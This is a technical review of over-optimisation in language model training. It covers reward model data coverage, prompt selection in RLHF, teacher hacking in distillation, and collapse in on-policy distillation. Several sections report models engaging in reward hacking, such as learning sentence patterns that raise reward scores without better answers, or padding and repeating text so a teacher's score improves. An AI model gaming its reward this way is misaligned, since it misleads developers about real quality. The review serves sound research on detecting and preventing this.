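In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the proxy was trained only on that round's 1,000 comparisons. The amount of data was the same, but the answers came from a model that had already been optimised. This supports the explanation that proxies fail on answers unlike those in their training data. It also shows the value of collecting answers like those that optimisation produces, and covering them may not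 require more varied answers.

Two other comparisons kept the amount of data fixed. Mixing answers from all the rounds so far was only slightly better than using those from the latest round alone. Including every prompt exactly once was also only slightly better than sampling prompts at random, and the team concludes that prompt coverage matters little. But the difference in coverage between these two conditions was small. If each round used the same 1,000 prompts, a random quarter of each of four rounds would include about 68% of them. Using all the data from every round worked best.

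Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied prompt coverage much more. They trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, starting from a set of 11,000 questions. A training set of 55,000 solutions could contain 5 solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of them. At equal size, more questions were better than more solutions per question. They tested whether the reward model could pick a correct solution from 4 or 64 attempts at new problems, and the advantage was larger with 64. Because correctness is the true measure of quality here, this is good evidence that prompt coverage makes a reward model more reliable at selecting among attempts. But the labels recorded correctness instead of preferences, and 64 attempts may be too few to show a peak in accuracy.

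Another experiment, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), compared whole datasets by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and testing them all on general instructions. A collection's coverage of the test comparisons helped explain accuracy, but coverage was not enough without clear differences in reward between the paired answers. Two of the collections focus on safety, so they differ from the others in much more than variety.

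No published experiment seems to change only the variety of preference data and then follow the gold score past its peak. Some tests stop too early to reach the peak. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing which pairs to label on a fixed budget, using two outside reward models as judges. It selects the best of 8 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.2.

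### Fewer prompts with more answers

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion from Hou and colleagues. They started with HH-RLHF, which has two answers per prompt, and added up to two more from other models. They then fixed the total number of answers at 48,000 and spread it over more or fewer prompts. Some models learned from the whole ranking with a method called preference ranking optimisation (PRO), and others learned only from the top answer with SFT. A separate reward model scored the results:

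| Training | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers each | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Four answers per prompt also beat two in all four cases with a budget of 6,000 answers. The team's explanation is that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities the model already has, while extra answers show more clearly what people prefer.

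The SFT results suggest a simpler explanation. SFT used only the best answer to each prompt, and the best of four is usually better than the best of two. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above. The models may therefore have improved because they were trained on better answers, whether or not the answers were more varied. A ranking of four also contains six pairs, so the sets with fewer prompts held three times as many comparisons. A reward model produced all the rankings, and a human annotator would need more time to rank four answers than two.

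The conflict with Hou and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Song and colleagues went from two answers per prompt to four and trained the language model directly. Hou and colleagues used at least five solutions per question and trained a reward model that had to judge new problems. It may be worth collecting a few answers per prompt before adding new prompts becomes more useful.

Song and colleagues also tried to measure prompt diversity, using a score that multiplies the proportion of distinct word pairs in the prompts by the square root of the number of prompts. The score had a nearly linear relationship with performance, but the datasets ranged from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, so much of this reflects size. In a better test, they added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, chosen either at random or because they shared few word pairs with prompts already in the set. The second method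 raised the diversity score from 18.9 to 19.8 and improved performance in five of six comparisons, by about a quarter of a point on average. This is about a tenth of the gain from increasing the number of answers from two to four with 12,000 prompts (52.8 to 55.3 for OPT-1.3B with PRO).

Having more answers to choose from doesn't guarantee better preference pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers trained a Llama 3 model on one pair of answers per prompt. Pairing the best and worst of 5 answers gave a length-corrected win rate of 45.2% on AlpacaEval, while pairing the best and worst of 400 gave 42.0%. When they used answers about two standard deviations above and below the average reward, the win rate rose to 50.7%. A reward model is most likely to be wrong at its most extreme scores, though the researchers attribute the problem to overfitting.

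### Prompts that invite reward hacking

Developers also choose the prompts used to train the language model in reinforcement learning. These prompts need no human labels, so developers can easily add millions. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at ByteDance that added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million. The overall test score was 37.7 with or without the new prompts. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

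The main reward model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the team read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The language model had learned sentence patterns that raised its score without improving the answer, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

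The team therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They call this method Pre-PPO. On the harder of two test sets, it raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on coding and mathematics before other subjects raised it to 35.4. In a separate evaluation, human graders scored the model trained with both changes at 67.6 and the baseline at 64.4.

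Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce, but the main comparisons don't include a random 10% of the new prompts, so they can't show how much of the gain came from choosing low-scoring prompts rather than from adding fewer.

How long scores kept improving also depended on the type of reward. On tasks where a program could check the answer, for example by running code, scores improved throughout training. With a reward model, they improved for about 2,800 steps when it had correct solutions as references and for only about 2,100 when it did not.

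Shen and colleagues also found that the entropy of the model's answers fell steadily during training. Collecting new comparisons in several rounds can reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't stop this loss of variety, which probably makes later rounds less useful because comparing nearly identical answers reveals little. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same model from round to round instead of returning to the SFT model, its entropy fell, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

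With both changes to the training data, entropy stayed higher in creative writing and fell further in mathematics and coding. The selection had removed creative prompts whose sampled answers differed most from one another, because these earned high scores. Training on the prompts with the most varied answers therefore seems to have made the model's output less varied, perhaps because large differences between answers are easy for a reward model to detect and for the language model to exploit. Answer Divergence-Guided Selection did well by choosing such prompts, but it chose them for SFT, where the model has no score to exploit.

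### Combining several reward models

A developer can also keep the preference data unchanged and train several reward models on them, usually from different random starting points. The models' scores tend to be similar for familiar answers and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Suppose three models score a familiar answer 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and an unfamiliar one 0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. The averages are close (0.57 and 0.53), but the lowest scores are 0.5 and −0.2. Optimising the lowest score, known as worst-case optimisation, therefore steers the language model away from the unfamiliar answer more strongly than optimising the average does.

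Wolf and colleagues tried both methods by combining the reward models from successive rounds, so their models had learned from different answers. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both methods improved substantially and, by the fourth round, came close to the results of training one model on all the data. But running several reward models makes training slower and takes more memory. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If the longer answer is better in every comparison, all the models may learn to overrate length, and only comparisons in which a shorter answer wins would correct this.

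## Teacher hacking: distillation from a fixed dataset

Distillation has no reward model, but the teacher can play the same role. Training brings the student closer to the teacher, but the developer wants good answers, and even a strong teacher gets some wrong. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs in distillation. In their experiments, a student trained dozens of times on the same teacher-written answers kept getting closer to the teacher but began to move away from the model used as ground truth. Training on fresh answers prevented this, and using more prompts reduced it on two of the three tasks.

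### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

The definition compares the student with two other distributions over answers. One is the teacher's. The other, ρ, is the distribution that human experts would produce. Training creates a sequence of students, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a chosen measure of distance, teacher hacking occurs if, as k grows without limit,

distance(student k, teacher) falls while distance(student k, ρ) rises

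Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. An oracle, meaning a model that stands in for the truth, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it overrates the first answer and underrates the third. A student starts at 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16 and moves in a straight line to the teacher's probabilities:

| Student's probabilities | KL(teacher‖student) | KL(oracle‖student) |
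|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.32, 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.047 |

At the end, the student imitates the teacher perfectly and is about eight times as far from the oracle as it was at the start.

Tiapkin and colleagues treat this as the simple case, because the student starts nearer the oracle than the teacher. In practice the teacher is usually the better model, but hacking is still possible because the student can pass close to the oracle on its way to the teacher. If the student in the example starts at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and moves in a straight line toward the teacher, it reaches the oracle's exact probabilities along the way. Its distance from the oracle falls from 0.117 to 0 and then rises to 0.047. The student ends up better than it began, but stopping training earlier would have produced a better one.

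### The oracle, the teacher and the student

Nobody can calculate a model's distance from human experts, so the team replaced the experts with an oracle model, much as Gao and colleagues had replaced annotators with a gold reward model. The oracle is Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 3 billion parameters. The teacher and student are smaller T5 models, in most experiments T5-large and T5-base respectively. All three are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network processes the prompt and another generates the answer.

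The oracle first writes answers to real prompts, and the team trains the teacher on these. The teacher then writes answers of its own, and the student learns from them. The teacher is an imperfect copy of the oracle because it is smaller and learned from a limited sample. (For summarisation, the paper gives the size of this sample as 25,000 in the text and 100,000 in a table of settings.)

The team used three tasks:

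| Task | Dataset | Examples for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news article in one sentence | XSum | 200,000 |
| Translating from English to German | WMT-14 | 450,000 |
| Following instructions | Natural Instructions | 500,000 |

The student learns from the teacher's whole next-token distribution. For an answer of T tokens,

distillation loss = (1/T) × sum over positions of KL(teacher's next token‖student's next token)

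The two metrics use the same kind of sum without dividing by T, on prompts that the team kept out of training:

proxy metric = average, over answers written by the teacher, of the sum of KL(teacher‖student)

golden metric = average, over answers written by the oracle, of the sum of KL(oracle‖student)

Each sum, averaged over many answers, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Lower is better for both metrics. A developer can calculate the proxy metric in any real project, but calculating the golden metric requires an oracle.

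### Fifty epochs on the same answers

In the main experiment, the teacher wrote one answer to each XSum prompt, and the student trained on these answers for 50 epochs (passes over the data). The proxy metric kept falling, but the golden metric fell at first and then rose, so a plot of one against the other is U-shaped.

The team then switched to online data, keeping the same prompts. In one version the teacher wrote a new answer each time a prompt came up, and in another the student did. In both, the two metrics fell throughout and ended lower than with the fixed answers. But the training loss fell more slowly than with the fixed answers, because the student never trained on the same answer repeatedly.

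The golden metric also rose on the other two tasks with fixed answers but not with online ones. The same happened on XSum when the team replaced the loss and both metrics with reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats them equally.

Even with fixed answers, the golden metric was stable for the first one to three epochs, so the team recommends either online data or a small number of epochs. Some developers already stay within this range. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026), SFT lasted two epochs for the Olmo 3 models and two or three for DeepSeek-R1, but two projects with small reasoning datasets used 5 and 15 epochs.

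Fifty epochs of online training on 200,000 prompts require 10 million new answers, compared with 200,000 for a fixed dataset. The online student therefore trains on 50 times as many different answers, and this alone could explain the result, whether or not it matters that the answers are new. Mixing online and fixed data requires fewer new answers. When about 10% of the training batches contained new answers from the student and the rest came from the fixed set, the golden metric levelled off instead of rising. With 50%, the effect disappeared.

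### Looking for a bend in the proxy metric

With online data, the proxy metric followed a polynomial law:

proxy metric ≈ C × epochs^(−a)

Here C and a are constants. Taking logarithms gives

log(proxy metric) ≈ log C − a × log(epochs)

so on a plot with logarithmic axes the metric falls along a straight line. Suppose it is 16 after one epoch and 12.8 after two (these values are invented). Each doubling of the training time then cuts it by 20%, and the law predicts 10.2 after four epochs and 8.2 after eight. If the metric after eight epochs is really 9.5, the line has bent.

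With fixed answers, the metric stopped following the straight line at about the time the golden metric began to rise. Tiapkin and colleagues propose using this bend as a warning sign, since detecting it requires no oracle. They don't say how large a bend should cause concern, though, and a line can bend for harmless reasons, such as a small student nearing the best it can do.

The proxy metric can also miss increases in the student's true error. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study a true teacher, a teacher and a student that are all simple two-layer networks. The true teacher's output depends on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks. Hara and Hino prove that the factor's strength doesn't affect how the student learns or how closely it matches the teacher, because the factor never enters the training signal. However, a stronger factor increases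 the student's true error.

If each error is half the average squared difference between two outputs, then

student's true error − student's distance from teacher = teacher's true error + average of (truth − teacher) × (teacher − student)

When the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's. In the simulations, this gap grew to about 0.27 with the strongest hidden factor and the most complex true teacher. A developer who tracked only the student's distance from the teacher would see the same curve as with no hidden factor.

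This doesn't contradict the warning sign, because Hara and Hino's student trains on new inputs at every step instead of reusing data. A bend may therefore be a sign that a student has reused its data too often, but a straight line doesn't show that the teacher is right.

### Fewer prompts or more answers

To test diversity, Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of answers fixed and changed the number of prompts. One dataset had half of the prompts with two answers each, and another had a fifth of the prompts with five answers each. In a second test, they kept every prompt and had the teacher write two or three answers to each. They counted an epoch as the same number of training examples in every case, so all the students trained for equally long. For XSum, this works out as follows:

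| Dataset | Prompts | Different answers | Uses of each prompt in 50 epochs | Uses of each answer in 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the prompts, two answers each | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 50 |
| A fifth of the prompts, five answers each | 40,000 | 200,000 | 250 | 50 |
| All prompts, two answers each | 200,000 | 400,000 | 50 | 25 |
| All prompts, three answers each | 200,000 | 600,000 | 50 | About 17 |
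| Online teacher | 200,000 | 10 million | 50 | 1 |

Cutting the number of prompts barely changed the training loss or the proxy metric, but it made the golden metric slightly worse. The golden metric stayed between about 19 and 21 in all three runs. The result also weakens the case for the warning sign, because students with nearly the same proxy curve had moved different distances from the oracle.

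The same happened with Natural Instructions, but on the translation task the number of prompts made almost no difference. The team suggests that the translation dataset was not very diverse to begin with, since it contains only fairly short sentences.

Giving every prompt two or three answers improved both metrics on XSum and moved the curves towards those of the online teacher. It also improved the golden metric on the other two tasks, especially translation. The translation results therefore seem to depend on how often the student reuses each answer and not on the number of prompts, while the results on XSum and the third task depend on both.

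The paper names data diversity as the key factor in preventing hacking, a stronger claim than these tests support. The team varied how many different prompts and answers the student trained on, but not how much a given number of prompts differed from one another. By this measure, 40,000 articles about football are as diverse as 40,000 articles about all kinds of news. A more direct test would compare two such sets with the same number of answers per prompt.

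The team advises spreading a fixed number of answers over as many prompts as possible and, if the prompts are fixed, collecting more answers to each. Work on reasoning models supports the second recommendation better than the first. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) describes a model trained to reason about images and text. When its developers kept the same questions but increased the teacher answers to each from one to eight, the average test score rose from 50.5 to 55.2. The dataset also became larger, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

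In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 1, 4 and 16 teacher answers per question while keeping each dataset at 31,600 examples. They chose 16 for mathematics, coding and science, although this meant using far fewer questions. They also got better results from the best one or two sources of questions than from a mixture of 8 or 16. Extra answers may add more variety to reasoning data than to summarization data, because two long solutions to a problem can take quite different routes, while a teacher's summaries of one article are probably much alike. Having 16 answers per question also lets a developer build a much larger dataset when good questions are scarce. The studies also measured different things. Guha and colleagues used test scores, which can improve even if the student moves away from an oracle's distribution.

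### Is it just overfitting?

A student that trains on the same examples 50 times may overfit. To distinguish overfitting from teacher hacking, Tiapkin and colleagues measure the proxy metric on held-out prompts. The metric rises if the student overfits and keeps falling if it is hacking the teacher.

By this test, most of the runs with fixed answers did not show ordinary overfitting. The exception was the run that distilled T5-large into T5-small, where the proxy metric rose slightly. The team suggests the larger size difference may be the reason. When T5-base was the teacher of T5-small, the proxy metric levelled off while the golden metric rose. The team counts this as teacher hacking, although its definition requires the distance from the teacher to fall.

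The name "teacher hacking" may be misleading even where the proxy metric fell, because it implies that the student got worse by matching the teacher too well. The online students matched the teacher better than the offline student did, and they were also closer to the oracle. If closeness to the teacher were itself harmful, they should have done worst. In over-optimisation of a reward model, by contrast, the gold score falls because the proxy score has been pushed too high.

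The students were also still far from the teacher. On XSum, the proxy metric stayed at about 7 or higher in all of these runs. At 7, a typical answer from the teacher is about 1,100 times as probable under the teacher as under the student. So the rise in the golden metric looks like a kind of overfitting that appears there before it appears in the proxy. It is probably not the last step of the example with three answers, where the student settles on the teacher's exact mistakes.

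The metrics may diverge partly because the proxy metric uses answers written by the teacher and the golden metric uses answers written by the oracle. Fifty epochs of training on the teacher's answers could make a student better at continuing such text and worse at continuing other text. This can't explain all of the divergence, because in the reverse-KL version the student writes the text for both metrics, and the proxy metric still fell while the golden metric rose.

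The teacher's flaws must contribute, because with a perfect teacher the two metrics would be identical. The experiments don't show how much they contribute. Improving the teacher in steps while keeping the same fixed dataset would help to answer this. If the flaws are the main cause of the rise in the golden metric, that rise should shrink as the teacher improves.

Word-for-word memorisation seems an unlikely cause. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters on a million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue its first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. Models memorised 0.17% of the passages under ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.07% when they learned from the probabilities of a 12-billion-parameter teacher. The student memorised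 only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but an ordinary model of the student's size had not.

This makes sense because the teacher usually divides its probability among several tokens, so even a student that matches it perfectly isn't certain of the next one. But these students trained for only four epochs, and Borkar and colleagues used human text, so the result may not hold for students trained for 50 epochs on a teacher's answers.

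Two other problems are easy to confuse with teacher hacking. In the first, a student can pick up its teacher's attitudes by imitating it faithfully, as in the experiments by Tang and Yen. In the second, which *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls "student-induced teacher hacking", a student writes text on which the teacher happens to agree with it.

### Larger models and real performance

All the models in the teacher-hacking experiments are small by current standards, and most language models now use a single decoder to read the prompt and write the answer. More importantly, Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between distributions, not the quality of the summaries or translations. In a plain-language summary, they write that a student trained repeatedly on the same examples learns shortcuts instead of real language skills. The distances alone can't establish that, because a student could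 move away from the oracle by choosing different but equally good wording.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that distillation can improve a student's results on new data even though the student's predictions remain surprisingly far from the teacher's.

Experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues challenge the advice to stop after a few epochs. The team trained decoder models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on long worked solutions, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Olmo3-7B reached an average accuracy of 39% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions after 32 epochs on 1,600 solutions, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200 solutions. Yet the loss on held-out solutions rose with the number of epochs, even as the model got better at solving problems. This loss is roughly equivalent to the proxy metric, since it measures how well the model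 predicts new text from the teacher.

Part of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. They finished 24% of answers after one epoch of training and about 89% after 32. Repetition stopped helping at a point that depended on the model. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 epochs, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128 epochs on a correspondingly smaller dataset.

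Kopiczko and colleagues also varied the teacher, training Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from a Qwen3 model with either 8 billion or 0.6 billion parameters. They compared two training lengths, and the table shows the best result at each length. The pass rate is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of several attempts.

| Teacher | Training steps | Best average accuracy | Best pass rate |
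|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 6,400 | 21.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 25,600 | 20.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 6,400 | 26.1 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 25,600 | 35.5 | 66.6 |

With the weak teacher, more training did not help and may have hurt, although accuracy fell by less than one point. The student is much larger than this teacher, so this setup may resemble the simple case in the definition, where the student starts nearer the truth than the teacher. The best results at the longer length also came from larger datasets, of 800 or 1,600 solutions instead of 200 or 400. More solutions helped a great deal when the teacher was good but couldn't make up for a poor one.

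Fixed data can still be useful for current models on practical tasks. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a Qwen3.5-9B student learned to write software from a 27-billion-parameter teacher, using recorded coding sessions that the student had produced before training. It gained a little over two points on each of three benchmarks. The training budget was limited, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the student trained on the same sessions for 50 epochs.

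## When the student writes the training text: on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training answers and the teacher scores each token. The answers are always new, which was enough to prevent teacher hacking in the experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues. But many of the answers in those experiments were short, such as one-sentence summaries. In 2026, several groups distilled long mathematical solutions this way and found a different failure, in which a student can get closer to its teacher by writing bad text on which the two models agree.

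### How the teacher scores each token

The method minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher), on answers the student has written. Most implementations look only at the token the student actually wrote and give it a score called the advantage:

advantage = log( teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token )

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the student outputs "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. Then "yes" has an advantage of −0.59 and "no" has an advantage of 1.61. The average advantage, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.37, which is minus the KL divergence. This average is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

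Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe the teacher as an implicit reward model. The reward is the log-probability that the teacher assigns to the student's text, and the rest of the training objective encourages the student to keep its entropy high. The student's training therefore depends on how well the teacher scores the student's text, which may be very different from the teacher's own.

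### Repetition makes the teacher agree

Once a sentence has occurred several times in a row, language models tend to predict that it will occur again. *Mismatch Matters* measured how this affects distillation. The researchers took loops from a student's answers, built texts that repeated each loop a chosen number of times, and compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the same tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between the two models' predictions 63-fold. Given the start of a loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases.

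The student was the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher was the larger, post-trained Qwen3-8B. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On nine mathematics tests, accuracy started and ended at 6.9%. The answers averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them lacked a final answer in the required format. A second student, whose predictions were much closer to its teacher's from the start, improved from 37.1% to 45.7% with the same method.

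These results show that repetition lowers the divergence, but not that the lower divergence makes repetition spread. As Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, the usual update gives each token only its own advantage. A token that starts a loop therefore gets no credit for the agreement that follows. The experiment does establish that the teacher barely corrects a student that is already in a loop.

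*Mismatch Matters* proposes a remedy called TIDE, which trains the student only where it and the teacher disagree most. TIDE limits the penalty for tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability. It also trains the student on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, many of which the student would almost never write. With TIDE, accuracy rose to 20.3% and the average length fell to 7,294 tokens.

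### High scores for bad answers

Cui and colleagues studied a similar collapse with the same student and a smaller teacher, Qwen3-4B. They capped answers at 8,192 tokens and tested the models on problems from three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reached the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
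| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher gave high scores to answers that it hardly ever wrote itself. When the team ranked the untrained student's answers by average advantage, the top tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. With a better-matched teacher and student, the top answers were shorter and more often correct.

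The collapsed student had learned the teacher's preferences very thoroughly. The team measured how far training had shifted the student's probabilities towards the tenth of the early answers that the teacher scored highest and away from the lowest tenth. This measure was about 26 in the collapsed run and 0.07 in the successful one. The training loss converged smoothly in both runs, so it did not reveal the collapse.

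Accuracy did rise, from 0.2% to 5.4%, so this isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense, where the true measure gets worse. But a student that starts near zero has little accuracy to lose, and the training could have achieved much more. When the team ignored answers that reached the length limit, average accuracy on four tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers then counted. Starting from a student already trained with SFT gave 16.4%. Both changes kept the same teacher and altered only which of the student's answers it could reinforce.

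### Padding, stopping early and clipping

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trace extreme answer lengths to the way training averages the advantages. Suppose the first T0 tokens of an answer contain the reasoning and have a total advantage of A, and the rest is filler. For an answer of T tokens,

average advantage = A/T + ((T − T0)/T) × average advantage of the filler

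If 200 tokens of bad reasoning have a total advantage of −100, the average is −0.5. Adding 800 tokens of filler with an advantage of zero raises it to −0.1, although the reasoning is no better. The average can also improve if the answer ends early. A student that restates the problem and then stops scores well and avoids the penalties that reasoning might bring. The team saw answers grow very long in some runs and shrink to almost nothing in another, while the average advantage rose and accuracy fell.

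The formula explains why a long bad answer gets a weak correction, but it explains less well why a student would start padding its answers, because each token's update still uses only that token's advantage.

Clipping limits every advantage to a fixed range. If the −100 in the example came from 20 tokens at −5 each, a limit of −1 would reduce the total to −20. The same filler would then raise the average by 0.08 instead of 0.4, so clipping makes padding less profitable but doesn't remove the gain entirely. The team also tried a softer method, which replaces an advantage a with sign(a) × log(1 + |a|). This turns −5 into −1.79 and keeps the order of the advantages. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had been through reinforcement learning:

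| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Ordinary method | Clipping | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

With the larger teacher, clipping also shortened the answers. The accuracy gains, 0.1 to 2.3 points, are modest given that the paper credits clipping with eliminating length exploitation.

### Two ways to end an answer

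Some of the extra length comes from mismatched stop tokens. A model ends an answer by writing a special stop token, and pretrained and post-trained models often use different ones. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this mismatch in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, the two models in the collapse that Cui and colleagues studied. Whenever the student stopped, its stop token got a negative advantage because the teacher gave a higher probability to a different stop token. The student gave the teacher's token a probability of about one in 100 billion, so it almost never wrote that token and could not learn to use it. During training, the probability of the student's own stop token at the end of its answers fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

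Allowing either token to end an answer made almost no difference. Adding the two tokens' probabilities together before comparing the models greatly reduced the growth in length, and this also worked for Llama and Gemma models. Part of the collapse in the earlier experiments may therefore come from a technical mismatch, since a model that can't end its answer has to keep generating text.

Stop tokens don't fully explain the long answers. With another model, K2-Horizon, answers became long again late in training even after the student had adopted the teacher's stop token. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rapidly growing answers and worsening performance in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the problem isn't confined to very small models. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) found that cut-off answers can come to dominate the training data. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model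 and mixing training answers from different sources improved performance by 7.2% on average.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary method produced a weaker student when the teacher was stronger. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results to a mismatch in how the teacher and student reason. It measures their overlap by how many of the student's most probable next tokens are also among the teacher's. Of two teachers with broadly similar test scores, the one with the higher initial overlap gave better results.

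In one experiment, they distilled a model back towards the one it was trained from. The student was JustRL-1.5B, which some of the same researchers had made by improving a DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. When the original DeepSeek model was the teacher, the student lost all its gains. It fell to the same level with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher that scored slightly higher than the student. Moving towards a better model can therefore make a student worse, even without repetition.

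Bao and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in 25 combinations of Qwen2.5 teachers and students, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the average advantage as the proxy metric and compared it with accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. Every student improved at first, and some far surpassed their teachers. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 39.8%. In some runs accuracy later fell, most clearly with the smallest teacher, and whenever it did, the proxy metric kept rising. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with reward models. But Bao and colleagues measured the proxy on training prompts, which the students saw up to ten times, so overfitting to those prompts could explain part of the gap between the proxy and accuracy.

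A student can also lose strengths that its teacher lacks. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. A small Gemma student's score rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above its teacher's 68.9%, and then fell to 73.7%. The method used forward KL on the student's own actions instead of the usual reverse KL, so reverse KL did not cause the drop.

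The team explains the rise and fall with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, so it succeeds in 10%. If the student improves on the second decision much faster than it declines on the first, its success rate rises to 82% before settling at the teacher's 69%. Here the student gets worse because it matches its teacher too well, which the experiments with fixed answers did not establish. Switching off the teacher's corrections for actions that had led to success, and keeping those actions probable, raised final success by up to 15.2 points.

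### Many prompts or many answers

Wang and colleagues compared training on one student answer to each of many prompts with training on two or eight answers to each of proportionally fewer prompts, at the same total compute. One answer per prompt gave the highest final accuracy. With the paper's batch size of 128, eight answers per prompt would leave 16 prompts in each update.

Yet *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He et al., 2026) found that a student can learn a lot from a single prompt. Each update used 64 new answers. After 300 updates, training on one mathematics problem had raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 66.9%, while training on a dataset of about 17,000 problems had raised it to 70.8%. Training on 16 problems on different subjects matched the full dataset.

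The team's explanation is that a student learns from the situations its answers lead to, where a situation is the prompt plus the text so far. They sorted the situations that arose in training on the full dataset into 200 clusters. Answers to one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters, and answers to the 16 problems reached 98.9%. In a further test, 16 problems from 16 different clusters of prompts gave much better coverage and accuracy than 16 problems from a single cluster. This is unusually clean evidence that prompt diversity helps, because the number of prompts stayed the same.

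The prompts don't have to contain problems. Students trained on ordinary chat requests, or on an empty prompt with only the marker that starts the student's reasoning, scored within about one point of students trained on real mathematics problems. Prompts seem to be useful here because of the text they lead the student to write.

Wang and colleagues' result is harder to explain by coverage. If each update drew new prompts, even the runs with eight answers per prompt would have used far more than 16 prompts in total. A more likely reason is that eight answers to one problem overlap, so each update contains less new information. The two teams also used different students, and Wang and colleagues' base model was further from its teachers.

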